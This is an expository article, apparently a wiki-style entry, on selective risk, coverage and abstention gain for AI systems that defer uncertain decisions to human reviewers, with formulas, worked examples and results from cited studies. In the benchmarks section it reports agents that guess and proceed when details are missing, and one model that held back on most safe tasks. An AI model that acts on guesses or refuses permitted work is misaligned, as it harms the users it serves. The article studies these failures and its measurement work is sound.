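# Selective risk and abstention gain: measuring AI systems that defer uncertain decisions to human review

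## When a system defers a decision instead of acting

Selective risk and abstention gain are measures for AI systems that make some decisions themselves and pass the rest to a human reviewer. Selective risk is the average loss on the decisions the system makes itself, where loss is usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Abstention gain is how much lower that average is than the system's average loss would have been if it had made every decision itself. The idea of letting a machine decline to decide dates from the character-reading machines of the 1950s. It has new importance with AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

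A hospital auditing its records might want to know whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this and similar questions. With access to the patient's record, the agent has to establish a baseline for creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), find the time of the scan, follow the creatinine values afterwards, check for chronic dialysis, apply the clinical standard and cite its evidence. It then returns a verdict and a percentage confidence. An ordinary benchmark scores only the verdict, but the hospital must also decide whether to file the verdict as it stands or have a clinician look at it first.

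### The parts of the set-up

The verdict is the proposed decision, and the stated percentage is the confidence score. The hospital sets a threshold, say 85%, and the system accepts every verdict that scores at or above it and defers the rest. An accepted decision takes effect without prior review. A deferred one goes down a review path, where the clinician can also be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review succeeds 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians check the deferred cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on this kind of system, also lists using a stronger model or collecting more data as alternatives to human review.

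In the kidney audit, the agent reaches a verdict before the deferral rule applies, so someone can later check whether its verdicts on the deferred cases were right. If an agent stops halfway through a case, there is no verdict to check, which makes it much harder to work out what deferral gained.

A confidence score has to rank decisions by how likely they are to be right, but it does not have to be a true probability, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. An agent that states 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time is badly calibrated, but its score can still help decide what to defer if the agent is wrong more often when it states 70%. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for networks that label photographs from the ImageNet collection. One score was the network's highest output. The other measured how much the output varied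 over repeated runs with random parts of the network missing. When the network answered only on the 60% of photographs that each score ranked highest, its error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

A score can also be too coarse to use. One model in the kidney audit produced only five confidence levels across all its cases, which leaves very few places to set a threshold.

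### What counts as deferral

The literature uses "abstain" for several different behaviours, and a count that mixes them will mislead.

Two of the four possible verdicts in the clinical audit are "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medically ambiguous evidence. An indeterminate verdict was correct in 150 of the 750 cases. Chatrath and colleagues call returning such a verdict task-level abstention, and they distinguish it from deployment-level escalation, the decision to send a finished verdict to a reviewer. An indeterminate verdict at 95% confidence can skip review, while a "yes" at 60% confidence goes to the clinician.

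They also tested a rule that ignores this distinction and sends every indeterminate verdict to review, however confident the agent is. They expected it to waste clinicians' time, but it sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% under the confidence rule, averaged over all the reliability targets and systems they tried. This happened because indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for "yes" and "no", so the type of verdict helped identify likely errors. On this evidence, the distinction does not reduce the amount of review. There is still a reason to keep it, since a rule that ignores it can never accept a correct indeterminate verdict, works only while such verdicts stay unreliable, and would not reveal that they had improved.

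A model can also have "I don't know" among its possible answers. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this from deferral by where the choice comes from. The model learns in training when to answer "I don't know", whereas the operator imposes deferral afterwards and can move the threshold at will. An application can use both. An "I don't know" works like any other deferral if it goes to a reviewer, and is a missing answer otherwise.

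Refusal differs from deferral. A model or its provider may refuse a request because a policy forbids it, which leaves no proposed decision for anyone to review. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, excludes from its accuracy figures any run in which the provider blocked the request, because the agent never made a choice. But it counts an agent as abstaining when it finds a legal hold on some files and declines to delete them. A high abstention score on such a benchmark may therefore involve no reviewer.

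Asking for clarification differs from deferral because the agent still makes the decision once it has an answer. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah or how much. The agent should ask for those two details and then carry on. It defers, in the sense used here, only when neither a question nor a quick check can settle the matter and it hands the decision to a human operator. Under the paper's rule, the agent pauses when a precondition is missing, such as a required field or an approval, rather than when its confidence is low. An agent can be 99% sure that the user wants a database deleted and still lack permission to delete it. No confidence threshold will catch that case, so a deployed system probably needs both kinds of rule.

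### From the reject option to learning to defer

Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, assigning a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition. The best system is then the one with the lowest expected total weight. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between a system's error rate and its reject rate.

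In the simplest case, an error has a loss of 1 and deferring to a human has a fixed loss of *c*. Acting on a decision that is right with probability *p* has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so acting is better when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. If the loss from deferring is a tenth of the loss from an error, the system should act only when its decision is more than 90% likely to be right.

In many settings nobody can put a figure on *c*. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) recounts that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) set the cost models aside for this reason. They instead studied the trade-off between risk and coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers the error rate on the remaining cases. The operator can see the whole curve and pick a point on it without first choosing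 a value for *c*.

Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this approach to deep neural networks. The user of their method chooses a maximum error rate instead of a penalty for abstaining, which they suggest would be hard to set for an autopilot that hands the car back to its driver. An algorithm then uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the true error rate below that maximum with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their network erred on about 6.5% of images when it labelled all of them. With a target of 1%, it labelled 79% of the test images and erred on 0.9% of those. The method does not address what happens to the images left unlabelled.

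Research on learning to defer, including Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), includes the human expert in the model. A classifier proposes answers, a second function called the rejector determines whether the classifier or the expert decides each case, and the total loss includes the mistakes of both. If the loss adds no penalty for review, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. This can differ considerably from deferring the cases that look uncertain. For example, a classifier with 60% confidence should keep a case that the expert gets right only half the time, while one with 95% confidence should defer a case that the expert gets right 99% of the time.

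The expert's strengths should also shape what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, with an expert who classifies the larger group perfectly and a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, it has to fit both groups and will probably fail on both. Training that accounts for the expert lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. This requires a record of the expert's past decisions, which a new deployment may not have.

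*CASEL* (2026) applies the older threshold rule, previously used for labels, to an agent's individual tool calls, and expresses the harm an action does as a loss between 0 and 1. Its score measures risk, so the agent carries out low-scoring actions directly.

### Benchmarks that reward acting

Most tests of agents don't account for deferral. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agent benchmarks reward proceeding, and so cannot show whether the agent should have proceeded. Suppose an agent lacks a detail it needs, and a guess would be right 30% of the time. Under a score that counts finished tasks, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. Stopping to ask earns nothing if the test has nobody to answer, so guessing can never score worse than asking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this incentive "compliance bias".

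Their examples come from well-known benchmarks. The database tasks in AgentBench compare the final state of a table with the correct one, so an agent that guesses the right record number scores the same as one that checks it. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, limits the number of steps, so an agent that uses some of them to check its work may run out. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who observed that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

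Their own experiment used 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 of them, something was missing and the agent should have paused, while in the other 24 the user had supplied everything. With no special safety instructions, GPT-4o held back in 53.3% of the hazardous tasks and completed 79.2% of the safe ones. A completion score would have included only the second figure. Claude Opus 4.6 held back in 61.7% of the hazardous tasks but completed 29.2% of the safe ones.

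The argument about scoring seems right from how the points work, even without the experiment, which gives it weaker support. With 24 safe tasks, a single task moves the completion rate by four percentage points, and the models are old by now. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is also the reverse of what an incentive to proceed would predict. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat it as a second form of compliance bias, which stretches the term. The two results do show that a test needs both tasks where acting is right and tasks where it is wrong. *AgentAbstain* includes both and labels each task by whether the agent should act, so the gap in the benchmarks has begun to close.

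### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A system that can defer decisions raises a similar problem, even when every case has a known right answer. Its accuracy on accepted decisions rises when it defers hard cases, so a system that accepts one easy case a day and gets it right scores 100%. Accuracy over all cases is also unreliable because it depends on how deferrals are scored. Counting them as errors penalizes caution, while counting them as successes gives a perfect score to a system that defers everything.

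*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) shows how much a single figure can leave out. It tests methods in which a language model questions itself before answering. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, one method raised accuracy on the questions answered by 2.87 percentage points and cut the rate of wrong answers by 4.22 points, about a third. It did so by withholding answers to 12.3% of the questions. Ordinary reasoning had got only 31.3% of those wrong, so more than two thirds of the cases sent to a reviewer would have been ones it had already got right. The 31.3% share is still much better than chance. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses this share as a measure of precision and notes that abstaining at random would only match the overall error rate, which was about 13% in the first paper's test.

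A system's accuracy without deferral does not determine how well it will perform when it can defer. Two of the systems in the clinical audit were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on their own, but the first needed a third more human review to meet the same reliability target because its confidence predicted its errors less well.

### The name "abstention gain"

"Risk", "coverage" and "selective risk" are established terms, but "abstention gain" is not, although similar quantities appear under other descriptions. *Knowing When to Quit* plots an "improvement over no abstention", measured in reward instead of loss. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) starts from the "risk without abstention" and splits the improvement into the part due to better answers and the part due to a better choice of which questions to withhold. The split matters because training a model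 to abstain can also change its answers. Abstention gain, as defined here, compares a system with itself, so better answers do not count as better deferral.

*ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026) measures the value of a retail pricing system's abstentions, in which it leaves the price unchanged, against a baseline of always acting. In its main scenario, acting gained 3.3% on products whose data could not identify the effect of a price change and 4.2% on the others, so abstaining lost money on average in both groups. This comparison includes the decisions where the system abstained, whereas abstention gain measures only the decisions it accepted. Abstention gain can therefore be large and positive even when the deferred cases turn out worse than if the system had acted.

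## How to calculate coverage, selective risk, always-act risk and abstention gain

You can calculate all four quantities from a log that records two numbers for each decision. The accept indicator *a* is 1 if the system carried out its decision without review and 0 if it deferred. The loss *L* is 1 if the system's own decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. For a deferred decision, *L* refers to what the system proposed, regardless of what the reviewer did later, so someone has to find out whether the deferred proposals would have been right, which is often hard. The calculations below assume a complete log.

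For example, a system might handle 1,000 decisions a day, of which 100 would be wrong if it always acted. It defers 200, of which 60 would have been wrong, and accepts 800, of which 40 are wrong. In the formulas, *N* is the number of decisions, Σ is the sum over all of them, and *c* now stands for coverage instead of the cost of deferral.

| Quantity | In words | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
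| Coverage (*c*) | Share of decisions the system accepts | Σ*a* / *N* | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Always-act risk | Average loss if the system had never deferred | Σ*L* / *N* | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Selective risk | Average loss on accepted decisions | Σ*aL* / Σ*a* | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Deferred-case risk | Average loss the system would have had on deferred decisions | Σ(1 − *a*)*L* / Σ(1 − *a*) | 60 / 200 = 30% |
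| Silent-error rate | Accepted wrong decisions as a share of all decisions | Σ*aL* / *N* | 40 / 1,000 = 4% |
| Abstention gain | Always-act risk minus selective risk | Σ*L* / *N* − Σ*aL* / Σ*a* | 10% − 5% = 5 points |

The gain is in percentage points. "A gain of 5%" could also mean that the risk fell by a twentieth, from 10% to 9.5%.

Selective risk and the silent-error rate count the same 40 errors but divide them by different totals. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes selective risk as the probability that a decision is wrong given that the system accepted it. The paper calls the silent-error rate "generalized risk" and describes it as the probability that a decision is both accepted and wrong. Selective risk is the relevant figure for a patient whose result has already gone through without review.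 The silent-error rate suits a patient whose case has just arrived and may still go to a clinician.

Selective risk is the silent-error rate divided by coverage, so here it is 4% / 0.8 = 5%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates it this way over a window of decisions from a deployed model. Because selective risk is a ratio, averaging it over days with different coverage gives the wrong answer. If the system accepts 800 decisions on Monday with 40 errors, and 200 on Tuesday with 2 errors, the daily figures are 5% and 1%, which average 3%. The correct figure for the two days is the total number of errors divided by the total number of accepted decisions, which is 42 / 1,000 = 4.2%.

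### What the gain depends on

Every decision is either accepted or deferred. The always-act risk is therefore an average of the selective risk and the deferred-case risk, weighted by the size of each group:

always-act risk = *c* × selective risk + (1 − *c*) × deferred-case risk

Subtracting the selective risk from both sides leaves the gain on the left. On the right, *c* × selective risk minus the whole selective risk is −(1 − *c*) × selective risk, so

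**gain = (1 − *c*) × (deferred-case risk − selective risk)**

In the example, this is 0.2 × (30% − 5%) = 5 points, which matches the direct calculation. Because the identity is arithmetic, it holds for any log in which the system accepted some decisions and deferred others, whatever confidence score or rule it used.

The gain is positive only if the deferred decisions would have had a higher error rate than the accepted ones. If the system chose its 200 deferrals at random, 20 of them would have been wrong on average, leaving 80 errors among the 800 accepted decisions. The selective risk would then average 10%, the same as the always-act risk, so the average gain would be zero. The gain on a single day would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. A gain of 5 points is about ten times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but a gain of half a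 point on one day's log would be only weak evidence that the system defers the riskier decisions.

Different amounts of review can produce the same gain. Suppose a second system also has an always-act risk of 10%. It defers 500 decisions, 75 of which would have been wrong, and accepts 500, 25 of which are wrong. Its selective risk is 5% and its gain is 0.5 × (15% − 5%) = 5 points, the same as the first system's. It needs 2.5 times as many reviews because its confidence score is worse at separating correct decisions from wrong ones.

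The identity can also recover a figure that a publication omits. *GLiDE* gives results for a model that chooses an answer from a list. The model was right on 81.5% of all its answers. It gave 67.9% of them with at least 80% confidence, and 95.0% of those were right. Deferring the rest therefore gives a gain of 18.5% − 5.0% = 13.5 points. Dividing this by the deferral rate of 32.1% gives a gap of 42 points between the risks of the deferred and accepted answers. The deferred-case risk was therefore about 47%, so more than half of the deferred answers would have been right.

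A second form of the identity compares the deferred cases with all cases, instead of with the accepted ones:

gain = ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (deferred-case risk − always-act risk)

In the example, this is 0.25 × (30% − 10%), again 5 points. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* contains a close relative of this equation, with an extra term for models whose answers change when they learn to abstain:

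selective risk = always-act risk / *c* − answering term − ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × deferred-case risk

The always-act and deferred-case risks here are the original model's. The answering term is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. If a system only adds a threshold, this term is zero and the equation reduces to the second form above.

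The extra term mattered when the paper compared TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain, with the untrained model plus a confidence threshold at the same coverage. Of the questions that the TruthRL models withheld, the untrained models had got 84.29% wrong, averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset. For the threshold, the figure was 84.64% with the best of the three confidence scores compared. The TruthRL models were no better at choosing which questions to withhold, but their answering term averaged about 5 points.

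### Measures that resemble the gain

Publications use at least three other measures of the benefit of deferral. The table gives their values for the example, for a system that defers 200 decisions at random (on average), and for one that defers everything.

| Measure | Example | 200 deferred at random | All deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention gain | 5 points | 0 points | undefined |
| Fall in the silent-error rate | 6 points | 2 points | 10 points |
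| Relative reduction in accepted errors | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | 30% | 10% | 10% |

**The fall in the silent-error rate** is the drop in accepted errors as a share of all decisions, including deferred ones. The rate falls from 10% under always acting to 4%, a drop of 6 points, which is the 60 deferred errors divided by 1,000 decisions. Deferring the same number of decisions at random would have cut the rate by 2 points, and deferring half of all decisions at random would have cut it by 5. Because random deferral also lowers this rate, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* warns against judging abstention by the share of all questions answered wrongly. It describes a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions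 wrongly, compared with 8% for the second. But the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

Figures for a single result can differ widely. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, the self-questioning method lowered the rate of wrong answers by 4.22 points and raised accuracy on answered questions by 2.87 points. Withholding the same number of questions at random would have lowered the rate of wrong answers by about 1.6 points. The rise in accuracy is closer to the abstention gain, which is about 2.5 points when calculated with the second form of the identity. The 0.4-point difference may come from averaging over eleven models, or from answers that the self-questioning improved.

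**The relative reduction in accepted errors** appears as "risk reduction" in the work of Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*:

risk reduction = (errors if always acting − accepted errors) / errors if always acting

The classifier sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six diagnostic categories. Fixed rules then defer a note if the classifier's confidence is low, the symptoms in the text do not support the diagnosis, or there are signs of a language-related problem. The rules never change a diagnosis, so the study compares the same predictions with and without deferral.

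On 5,000 notes, the classifier made about 1,425 errors. The rules sent 861 of them to review and let 564 through, a risk reduction of 60.4%. Coverage was 72.3%, and the error rate fell from 28.5% over all notes to 15.6% over accepted ones. The abstention gain is 12.9 points, or 45% of the always-act risk. The 60.4% is the share of the classifier's errors that went to review, so readers will overestimate the benefit if they take it to mean that an accepted diagnosis is 60.4% less likely to be wrong. Deferring the same number of notes at random would have sent 27.7% of the errors to review on average.

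**Abstention precision**, the measure from *Knowing When to Quit*, equals the deferred-case risk if every error has a loss of 1. It means little without the always-act risk to compare it with. In that paper, Phi-3 solved only 16% of a set of competition-level mathematics problems, so abstaining at random would have had a precision of 84%.

Precision can also be barely better than chance when the gain is very large. The method in *Knowing When to Quit* stops a model partway through an answer that looks unlikely to succeed. When it withheld 90% of Phi-3's answers, 64% of the rest were right, a gain of 48 points. The implied precision is about 89%, only 5 points better than chance. When a system defers nearly every case, the error rate among deferred cases must be close to the overall error rate.

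Precision can also be high when the gain is small. If the system in the running example deferred only 10 decisions, 9 of them wrong, its precision would be 90% and its gain 0.8 points. In the *GLiDE* figures, raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% increased the gain from 4.7 to 15.9 points but lowered precision from about 65% to 39%.

### Zero coverage and negative gains

A system that defers every case has no accepted decisions, so its selective risk is zero divided by zero. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines selective risk only when the system accepts at least one case. Software that fills in a zero instead would give the system in the example a gain of 10 points, the best possible score, for deferring every case. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent offers help at the right time, and records a measure as not applicable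 rather than zero when its denominator is zero. The same convention works for selective risk.

Coverage just above zero is almost as much of a problem, because the gain depends on very few decisions. If the system accepts one decision a day, its gain is 10 points when that decision is right and −90 points when it is wrong. Any gain at low coverage should therefore be reported with the number of accepted decisions. At full coverage no cases are deferred, so the deferred-case risk is undefined, but the gain is zero because selective risk equals always-act risk.

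The abstention gain is negative when the deferred decisions have a lower error rate than the accepted ones. Suppose that only 10 of the 200 deferred decisions would have been wrong. The other 90 errors are then among the 800 accepted decisions, so the selective risk is 11.25% and the gain is −1.25 points.

Abstention gain can be near zero or negative with real methods. *Knowing When to Quit* tested one method that asks a model, before it starts, whether it can answer the question correctly, and another that fine-tunes the model to signal when it should abstain. With both, accuracy on the remaining answers was often close to or below the accuracy without abstention. Asking a model whether it knows the answer is an obvious way to build a deferral rule, so it is worth checking whether the gain is negative.

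### The largest possible gain

Selective risk cannot fall below zero, so the gain can never exceed the always-act risk. In the example, the ceiling is 10 points, and the system achieves half of it. Reaching the ceiling requires room to defer every error. If the system can defer only 50 decisions, the best it can do is to defer 50 of the 100 errors, which leaves 50 errors in 950 accepted decisions and a gain of 4.7 points. When errors outnumber the deferrals, the general formula for the largest gain is

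largest gain = ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (1 − always-act risk)

This follows from setting the deferred-case risk to 100% in the second form of the identity. It also offers a way to judge a deferral rule. A perfect rule would need to defer 53 cases to reduce selective risk to 5%, while the system in the example defers 200.

Reaching that ceiling reliably would require knowing which decisions were wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses a less demanding benchmark, a hypothetical oracle that ranks cases by their true probability of being right. If every decision had the same 10% chance of being wrong, this oracle would have no basis for ranking them, and its average gain would be zero. A gain below the ceiling may therefore come from a poor confidence score or from errors that nobody could have predicted from the information available.

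Abstention gain can't exceed the always-act risk, so a less accurate system has more room to gain. In the orthopaedic study, the gain was 12.2 percentage points for English notes and 13.7 for Punjabi ones. Ranking the languages by gain would put Punjabi first, even though the system was least reliable on Punjabi notes. They had a higher error rate among accepted diagnoses, 16.8% compared with 14.6% for English, and more of them went to review.

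The ceiling also gives reason to doubt the size of the gain in that study. Ali and colleagues report that the classifier was 87.9% accurate on the full test data but 71.5% accurate on the 5,000 notes, which they describe as a random selection from that data. Chance would shift the accuracy of a sample that large by about one point, so something else must differ between the two sets. They caution that the smaller set is a reference point only for the deferral analysis, but they don't explain the difference. If the full-test accuracy were used, the always-act risk would be 12.1%, and no deferral rule could gain 12.9 points.

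### Weighting losses by severity

So far every error has had a loss of 1. The formulas also work if *L* is larger for worse errors, and Traub and colleagues allow any loss that is not negative. The gain is then measured in loss per decision instead of percentage points. The always-act risk is still the upper limit on the gain, but the more exact formula for the largest gain no longer applies, because it assumes that no error has a loss above 1.

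Weighting errors by severity can turn a positive abstention gain negative. Suppose that 4 of the 40 accepted errors in the example are severe, such as deleting a customer's records, and each have a loss of 100. The other 36 accepted errors and all 60 deferred ones are minor and keep a loss of 1. The total accepted loss is 436, or 0.545 per accepted decision. The deferred decisions would have had an average loss of 0.30 if the system had acted on them, and the average over all 1,000 decisions would have been 0.496. The gain is 0.496 − 0.545 = −0.049. It is negative because the system accepts all 4 severe errors, even though it defers 60 of the 100 errors.

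In this case, the gain is positive if a severe error has a loss below 51 and negative if the loss is above 51. Someone who sets that loss after seeing the results can therefore choose the gain's sign. Tang and colleagues call for a loss specified in advance, such as one for severe harm or one weighted by cost.

Unequal losses should also affect what the system proposes, before any deferral. For yes-or-no decisions, *GLiDE* gives the rule with the lowest expected loss, which is to answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is at least the loss from a false "yes" divided by the sum of the losses from a false "yes" and a false "no". If clearing a fraudulent payment causes nine times the loss of flagging a legitimate one, the system should flag any payment with at least a 10% chance of being fraudulent.

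A system that picks the likelier answer will clear a payment with a 20% chance of fraud, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Flagging it would have an expected loss of 0.8. If the system defers this payment, the always-act risk still includes the 1.8, so deferral appears to avoid all of it. But a better rule for choosing the answer would have removed more than half of that loss without a reviewer. A weighted gain is therefore meaningful only if the system already uses the same weights to choose its answers.

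### What happens after deferral

None of the formulas contains the outcome of a review. *Knowing When to Quit* fills this gap with an assumption. It gives every abstention a fixed reward *r* between 0 and 1, which stands for the value of whatever comes next, such as a human expert or a stronger model. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is then

average reward = (1 − *c*) × *r* + *c* × (1 − selective risk)

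In the running example, the average reward is 0.2 × *r* + 0.76 with deferral and 0.90 if the system always acts. Deferral raises the average reward only if *r* is above 0.70, the share of the deferred decisions that the system would have got right by itself. At *r* = 0.5, deferral lowers the average reward by 4 points, although the abstention gain is still 5 points.

The improvement in reward equals the abstention gain only when *r* = 0.95, the system's accuracy on the decisions it accepts. Anyone who reads the gain as an improvement in the whole system is therefore assuming that deferred decisions turn out as well as accepted ones, which is a strong assumption because the deferred cases are meant to be the hard ones.

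Chatrath and colleagues treat human review as part of the policy under evaluation and include its results and cost. The abstention gain, by contrast, excludes anything that happens after the system defers a decision. It is 5 points whether reviewers correct all 60 deferred errors within the hour or never open the queue.

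## How to estimate what would have happened had the system always acted

Always-act risk includes the loss the system would have incurred on the decisions it deferred. In live use, a reviewer makes those decisions and nobody carries out the system's proposals, so that part of the risk is unobserved.

In the running example, an operator who checks every accepted decision finds 40 errors among 800. The 200 deferred proposals could contain anywhere from 0 to 200 errors, so the always-act risk lies between 4% and 24%. The abstention gain therefore lies between −1 and 19 points, and the operator cannot tell from the accepted decisions alone whether it is positive.

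In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) tackle a similar problem that banks and courts face. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases them. The judge may know things that aren't in the data, so detained defendants can differ from released ones even when their records look alike.

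Rambachan and colleagues calculate a range of results, rather than a single estimate, from a stated limit on how far the two groups could differ. The operator in the example might assume that between 5% and 50% of the deferred proposals are wrong, where 5% is the error rate of the accepted decisions. The gain is then between 0 and 9 points. Rambachan and colleagues also report a "breakdown" level, the difference at which a conclusion stops holding. The gain stops being positive when the deferred-case risk falls to 5%, so to conclude that it is positive, the operator only has to judge whether the risk could plausibly be that low.

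To narrow the range further, an evaluator needs to know what the system would have done in each deferred case and whether that would have been right.

### Using a labelled test set

The simplest way to get both facts is to run the system on past cases with known answers, let it decide every case, and apply the deferral rule afterwards. This gives a complete log, but the result applies to live use only if the test cases resemble the live ones and the system has not trained on them. Resemblance is hard to guarantee. In the orthopaedic study, accuracy differed by 16 points between the full test data and a supposedly random selection from it.

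The labels can also be wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* used a language model to grade answers to factual questions and compared 300 of its grades with human ones. The grades agreed in 91% of cases. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, the model had marked a correct answer wrong.

Suppose a grader like this marks a tenth of the correct decisions in the running example as wrong. It then counts 116 errors among the accepted decisions and 74 among the deferred ones. Selective risk appears to be 14.5% instead of 5%, and always-act risk 19% instead of 10%, but the gain only falls from 5 points to 4.5 because grading mistakes made at the same rate in both groups mostly cancel out. If the grader makes these mistakes only on the deferred cases, which are likely to be harder to grade, the gain appears to be 6.4 points.

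### Recording the proposal and scoring it later

Before a live system defers a case to a reviewer, it can record the decision it would have made. Someone then scores that decision once the right answer is known. This method uses the real cases, so it does not depend on a test set resembling them.

This estimate requires the system to form a complete proposal for every case it defers. The right answer must also become known whatever the reviewer decides, which happens only for some decisions. If the system proposes that two invoices are duplicates, the supplier can later confirm whether they are. But if a reviewer blocks a payment that the system would have cleared, the customer has no charge to dispute, and the operator may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

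### Taking the reviewer's verdict as the truth

Counting a proposal as wrong whenever the log shows that the reviewer overruled it is circular, because it treats the reviewer as right by definition. Every mistake the reviewer makes then becomes an error in the system's score.

The bias can go in either direction. Suppose the decisions in the running example are all yes-or-no, and the reviewer gets a random 10% of deferred cases wrong. The reviewer then overrules 54 of the 60 wrong proposals and 14 of the 140 right ones. As a result, the deferred-case risk appears to be 34% instead of 30%, and the gain appears to be 5.8 points instead of 5.

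A reviewer who tends to go along with the system makes the gain look smaller than its true value of 5 points. If the reviewer approves 20 of the 60 wrong proposals and overrules none of the right ones, the gain appears to be 3 points. If the reviewer approves everything without looking, it appears to be −1 point.

A second person could check a random sample of deferred cases without seeing the system's proposal or the first reviewer's verdict. This prevents the proposal from biasing the second verdict, though the second person can also be wrong.

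### Letting some deferrals proceed

The operator can also let a random share of deferred decisions take effect without review. This reveals outcomes that a reviewer would have prevented, such as a dispute over a payment. It also lets through decisions the system has flagged as risky, so it is defensible only where an error does little harm.

Suppose 150 of the 200 daily deferrals are low-stakes, and the operator lets a random tenth of them, 15 a day, proceed without review. If 90 of the 300 decisions released over 20 days are wrong, the estimated error rate for low-stakes deferrals is 30%, give or take about 5 points. This lets through four or five wrong decisions a day that a reviewer might have caught. The selection has to be random because staff would probably pick the cases that look safe.

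The trial provides no data on the other 50 deferrals, in which an error would do more harm. They could contain between 0 and 50 errors a day, so even if the low-stakes estimate is exact, the gain could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.5 points. Assuming that high-stakes deferrals are wrong just as often would give a single figure, but the trial provides no evidence for this.

The released decisions should be marked as trial cases in the log. If they count as ordinary accepted decisions, selective risk rises from 5% to about 5.5% even though the deferral rule has not changed.

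### The counterfactual score

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) turns random release into a general method. Its example is a company that offers a free image classifier that abstains on some pictures and a paid version that never does. A customer with labelled pictures wants to know how good the paid version is before buying it, but doesn't know what the classifier would have predicted for the pictures on which it abstained.

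Choe and colleagues treat those hidden predictions as missing data. The classifier abstains on an input *X* with probability π(*X*), and *R* is 1 if it abstains and 0 if it answers. *S* is the score its prediction would receive, for example 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The customer sees *S* only when *R* = 0. The counterfactual score is the expected value of *S* over all inputs, including those where the classifier abstains. With this right-or-wrong scoring, it equals 1 minus the always-act risk.

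The data determine the counterfactual score under two conditions:

- **Missing at random.** Among cases with the same input, whether the classifier abstains must be unrelated to whether it would have been right. Abstained cases can still be harder on average, as long as the input accounts for the difference. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the evaluation data are independent of the training data, because the classifier cannot see the right answer when it decides whether to abstain.
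- **Positivity.** Every input must have at least some small chance, ε, of getting an answer. If the classifier always abstains on blurred pictures, it could be right or wrong on all of them and the customer's data would look the same.

The estimator uses two models fitted to the data. One, μ̂₀, predicts the score of an answered case from its input. The other, π̂, predicts the probability of abstention. The estimate is the average over all *n* cases of

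μ̂₀(*X*) + [(1 − *R*) / (1 − π̂(*X*))] × (*S* − μ̂₀(*X*))

An abstained case contributes only its predicted score, because its 1 − *R* is zero. An answered case adds a correction for how far its real score was from the prediction, with more weight if the classifier rarely answers such cases. If the classifier answers one blurred picture in five, each answered one gets a weight of 5, so it represents itself and four unanswered ones. The method is called "doubly robust" because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it can be small even when both models are somewhat inaccurate.

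Choe and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which a straight line separates two classes and 15% of the labels are wrong at random. Two classifiers, A and B, each tended to abstain near their own decision boundary. A was 86% accurate both on the cases it answered and on all cases. B was 81% accurate on the cases it answered and 74% accurate on all cases. B therefore has an abstention gain of about 7 points and A has none, even though A is the better classifier. A's errors come from the wrong labels, which are spread evenly, so abstaining near the boundary does not avoid them.

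Each of the simulation's 1,000 runs used 2,000 cases to estimate the difference between the two counterfactual scores. With flexible models for μ̂₀ and π̂, the doubly robust 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference in about 5% of runs, as they should. Intervals based on the predicted scores without the correction missed it in 91% of runs. When both models were linear, the doubly robust intervals missed it in every run, because neither model could fit the pattern of abstention. The method therefore needs suitable models as well as random abstention.

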